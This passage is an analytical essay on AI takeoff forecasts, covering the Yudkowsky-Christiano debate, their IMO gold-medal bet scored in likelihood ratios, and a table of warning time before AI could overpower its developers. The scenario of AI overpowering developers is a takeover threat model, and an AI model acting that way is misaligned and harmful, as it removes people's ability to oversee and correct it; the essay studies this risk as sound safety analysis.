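Lifland and colleagues kept only the runs of their model in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026. In those runs, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. When they also required a factor of 1.2 in May, the median moved later, because the speed-up in those runs had grown more slowly than in the typical run.

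But most of their new forecast doesn't depend on a feedback loop. They also extended the recent pace in a straight line and still got a superhuman AI researcher by about the end of 2027. A slope change can therefore shorten timelines considerably even if AI never speeds up research any further.

Erdil's position is also still consistent with the evidence, though Anthropic's speed-up is some evidence against it, since faster growth in training computation apparently didn't cause the speed-up. However, Anthropic's computing power was still growing, while a software-only singularity has to continue on a fixed supply. Better evidence against Erdil would be a company whose progress kept accelerating for a year or two after its supply of chips stopped growing.

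Yudkowsky and Christiano agreed that AI had jumped ahead at the board game Go, but disagreed about what the jump meant. Yudkowsky treated AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, as a sign that AI can leap ahead. Christiano tried to measure the leap. Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. By 2017, AlphaGo's successor was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. At the earlier rate, that gain would have taken 16 years instead of five, which put the program 11 years ahead of the earlier trend. Christiano subtracted some time from that figure, including at least two years for more powerful hardware, but his final best guess was still about ten years.

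Yudkowsky suspected that someone had chosen the measure with hindsight to make AlphaGo look predictable. Christiano replied that his graph of earlier progress dated from 2014. He also objected to giving much weight to DeepMind finding an expert who had made a very bad forecast. An expert can make a bad forecast even when progress follows its earlier trend.

Even a ten-year jump did little to settle their argument, because Christiano expects jumps in neglected fields and thought people had invested very little in Go. His defence is reasonable, but it would be more convincing if he had classified fields as crowded or neglected before seeing which jumped.

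### Christiano's complaint and Yudkowsky's reply

In 2021, Christiano was mainly frustrated that Yudkowsky expected AI to behave like no earlier technology, yet seemed to have no unusual predictions for the next few years. Christiano offered to bet on almost any quantity Yudkowsky chose. If the theory predicted wild events at the end and ordinary ones until then, nobody could check it in time.

Yudkowsky answered that the demand was unfair, like asking someone at the time of *Homo erectus* to predict early, measurable signs of global warming. Both men thought their own view fitted the ordinary world, so both would use the same trends to make short-term forecasts and would find little to bet on. Yudkowsky didn't think that agreeing on forecasts for 2023 meant they would agree on forecasts for the end.

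Christiano is right that Yudkowsky can't claim much support from events they both expected, but for the same reason, those events are little evidence against Yudkowsky. Suppose Christiano had assigned a 95% chance to fairly smooth benchmark progress until AI automates research, and Yudkowsky had assigned 90%. Observing smooth progress would then favour Christiano's view by a ratio of only 1.06.

Cotra helped Yudkowsky and Christiano find a more specific disagreement. It was about how long an AI, working without people, would need to improve itself into something vastly more powerful, and how that time would shrink as AI advanced. Both agreed that an AI that needed two years would come before one that needed two hours. Christiano thought the time might halve every year. At that rate, the two-year AI would come about 13 years before the two-hour one, because getting from two years to two hours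 takes about 13 halvings. Yudkowsky thought that GPT-3 would never succeed, however long it ran, and that the time could fall from "never" to something quite short.

In 2021 nobody could measure whether AI was speeding up its own development, because AI did almost none of the work of AI research. By late 2026 it did enough for a test to begin. Christiano had described an extreme scenario, which he thought unlikely, in which AI's output doubles once a year until AI takes over the research, then doubles in six months, then in three, and so on. If each doubling keeps taking half as long as the last, the whole series ends a year after the takeover. One speed-up to twice the old pace fits the first step of that series, but it also fits a one-time change in the trend. A second speed-up soon afterwards would be much harder to explain without a strong feedback loop.

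### The Olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky eventually found a short-term question they disagreed on, which was how likely an AI was to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) by 2025. The IMO is a yearly contest of six problems that awards medals by total score. Christiano recorded their predictions in early 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave an 8% chance that, in at least one year from 2022 to 2025, an AI built before the contest would win gold under its time limits. Yudkowsky had said at least 16%, and Christiano treated this as exactly 16% when Yudkowsky didn't raise it.

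They staked reputation rather than money. If gold was twice as likely on Yudkowsky's view as on Christiano's, then a gold medal would favour Yudkowsky by

0.16 ÷ 0.08 = 2

This likelihood ratio of 2:1 is one *bit* of evidence, which doubles the odds. Someone who had trusted the two men equally would now give Yudkowsky two-thirds of the weight. Both men thought a gold medal unlikely, so its absence would have been weaker evidence. The ratio would then have been 0.92 ÷ 0.84, or about 1.1 in Christiano's favour, which is roughly an eighth of a bit.

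Christiano also wrote that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%. He reasoned that this would suggest that engineering effort and social factors limit AI progress more than the slow, smooth scaling of machine learning does. He would also suspect that he was overconfident in general.

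He also said the result could not test the method of extending trends, because almost no trend existed for AI at the Olympiad. It also could not show whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because few people had worked on automated theorem proving. He called the bet mostly a test of one intuition about a field he had never worked in.

Christiano's update from 30% to 50% on a hard takeoff changes the odds from 3:7 to 1:1, which takes a likelihood ratio of about 2.3. Combined with his overall 8% probability of gold, this implies that he thought gold was about 13% likely if takeoff was going to be hard and 6% likely if it wasn't, though he didn't state these figures. His update on timelines implies nearly the same probabilities of gold, 13% if transformative AI was coming by 2040 and just over 6% if it wasn't.

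In July 2025, the final year the terms allowed, systems from OpenAI and Google both reached gold-medal standard by solving five of the six problems. Readers of Christiano's post at first disagreed about whether this met the terms. One thought it didn't yet count but was close to a win for Yudkowsky, while another argued that the necessary technical ability clearly existed. A later comment reports that a public prediction market on the question resolved to "yes", with Christiano's confirmation.

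Yudkowsky earned his bit for a single forecast, which is only weak evidence for his theory of takeoff. A reader who put the chance at 30%, and called this just an intuition, beat Christiano by a ratio of 3.75 without any theory of takeoff. Soon after the bet was announced, another reader bet the prediction market down from 58% to 40%, which was still far above Yudkowsky's figure. The market's few play-money traders therefore outscored Yudkowsky too, but that does not make them the best guides to takeoff.

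Christiano's reservations about the score also apply. He said neither man had thought about the question very carefully, and that it would be reasonable not to update much. Another reader suggested that the proper factor was closer to 1.05 than to 2.

A gold medal is a noisy measure of ability too. Christiano pointed out that four correct answers out of six are sometimes enough for gold, that some problems are hard for people but easy for machines, and that AI had four chances. He gave an AI only a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem, which he defined in most cases as the sixth. In 2025 both systems failed to solve the sixth problem, which is consistent with his forecast.

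He was right to update his timelines, because AI's mathematical ability had improved faster than he expected. The advances of the next 16 months confirmed that he had been too cautious, and his move from 25% to 40% now looks modest.

The full move to 50% on hard takeoff is harder to justify, because it would require gold to be more than twice as likely in a world heading for a hard takeoff as in one heading for a gradual takeoff. If Christiano had simply underestimated AI's progress in mathematics, gold was likely in both worlds. Superforecasters and AI experts, who were not all relying on his theory of takeoff, had also thought gold unlikely, so the result is mainly evidence of a forecasting error they shared.

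The few results available over time also look more like gradual progress than a sudden jump. By April 2024, a combination of language models and older geometry software had solved 27 of 30 Olympiad geometry problems, slightly more than the average gold medallist. Google DeepMind reached silver-medal standard across all subjects that July, and gold followed a year later. Each step was fast, but an observer in 2024 had plenty of warning that gold might be next.

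Christiano had said that he would update less if AI won gold in only some of the four years and couldn't solve the hardest problems, which is what happened. He was still right to take the result seriously, because companies turned to a neglected field and made rapid progress in it, much as he had said a gold medal would suggest. If they can do the same with AI research, takeoff could be abrupt. A likelihood ratio of about 1.5 seems more reasonable than 2.3, and would raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to about 40%.

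Later evidence now matters more than the medal. In Patel's November interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano gave roughly a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development didn't slow down. He based this on the growing automation of AI research, and he thought there was very little chance of a transition that "looks smooth".

Christiano was talking about how well society would cope, which depends on speed as well as continuity, so that remark need not be a concession to Yudkowsky. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, thinks that, apart from the timing, Christiano's picture is remarkably close to what he might have said in 2016. If so, Christiano changed his mind mainly about when takeoff will happen. One reader of the original bet suggested that people had confused slow timelines with smooth takeoff partly because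 Christiano seemed to believe in both.

### Warning time and a first mover's lead

Speed and discontinuity both reduce the time available to react, but in different ways. Suppose a clear warning comes when a capability index reaches 170, perhaps because a model does something alarming in a test, and AI can overpower its developers at 200. New models come out every two months. In two of the four cases below, a new method adds 20 points immediately after the warning. The last column shows the lead of a company three months ahead of its rivals, assuming that only this company has the new method.

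| Yearly progress | Jump | Time from warning to danger | New models in that time | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 points | None | 24 months | 12 | 4 points |
| 60 points | None | 6 months | 3 | 15 points |
| 15 points | 20 points | 8 months | 4 | 24 points |
| 60 points | 20 points | 2 months | 1 | 35 points |

A fast but continuous takeoff leaves less warning here than a slow one with a large jump, so continuous progress isn't necessarily safe. But the table leaves out one advantage of continuity, which is that the latest model resembles the next one, so a safety method that works on the first has a fair chance of working on the second. After a large jump, developers may be relying on methods they tested only on much weaker systems.

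The number of new models matters because developers correct course by trial and error. With 12 models they can find a problem, try a solution, discover that it fails and try again, but with only one they have to be right the first time. Yudkowsky's pessimism comes largely from expecting something like the last row.

*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that time during takeoff is more valuable than time before it, so it can be worth giving up some time before takeoff to have more during it. This makes sense if researchers learn most from systems close to the dangerous ones. The argument is much weaker if a jump in progress might eliminate that extra time, because researchers would then have given up the earlier time for nothing.

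A jump gives the leader an immediate advantage, but how long it lasts depends on the general pace of progress. Rivals moving at 15 points a year need 16 months to make up 20 points. At 60 points a year they need only four months, though a lot can happen in that time at that pace. Fast progress can therefore make a modest lead decisive even without a jump. At Erdil's figure of ten years' progress in six months, a company three months ahead would be five years of progress ahead at the old rate.

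Theft could shrink such a lead quickly. Christiano worries that if a company held back a powerful system for safety reasons, someone might steal the system or the methods behind it. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the training recipe for a superhuman AI researcher, and maybe the model itself. A leader facing that risk couldn't safely use its lead to slow down.

The positions also differ on how much warning the world has already had. Davidson and the AI Futures Project see a measurable speed-up in AI research as the early part of takeoff, which gives governments and companies a reason to act before the steepest part. Erdil thinks the speed-up may well fade, but agrees with Kokotajlo that even a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 calls for a serious plan. On Yudkowsky's view, the world may get no clearer warning than this speed-up.
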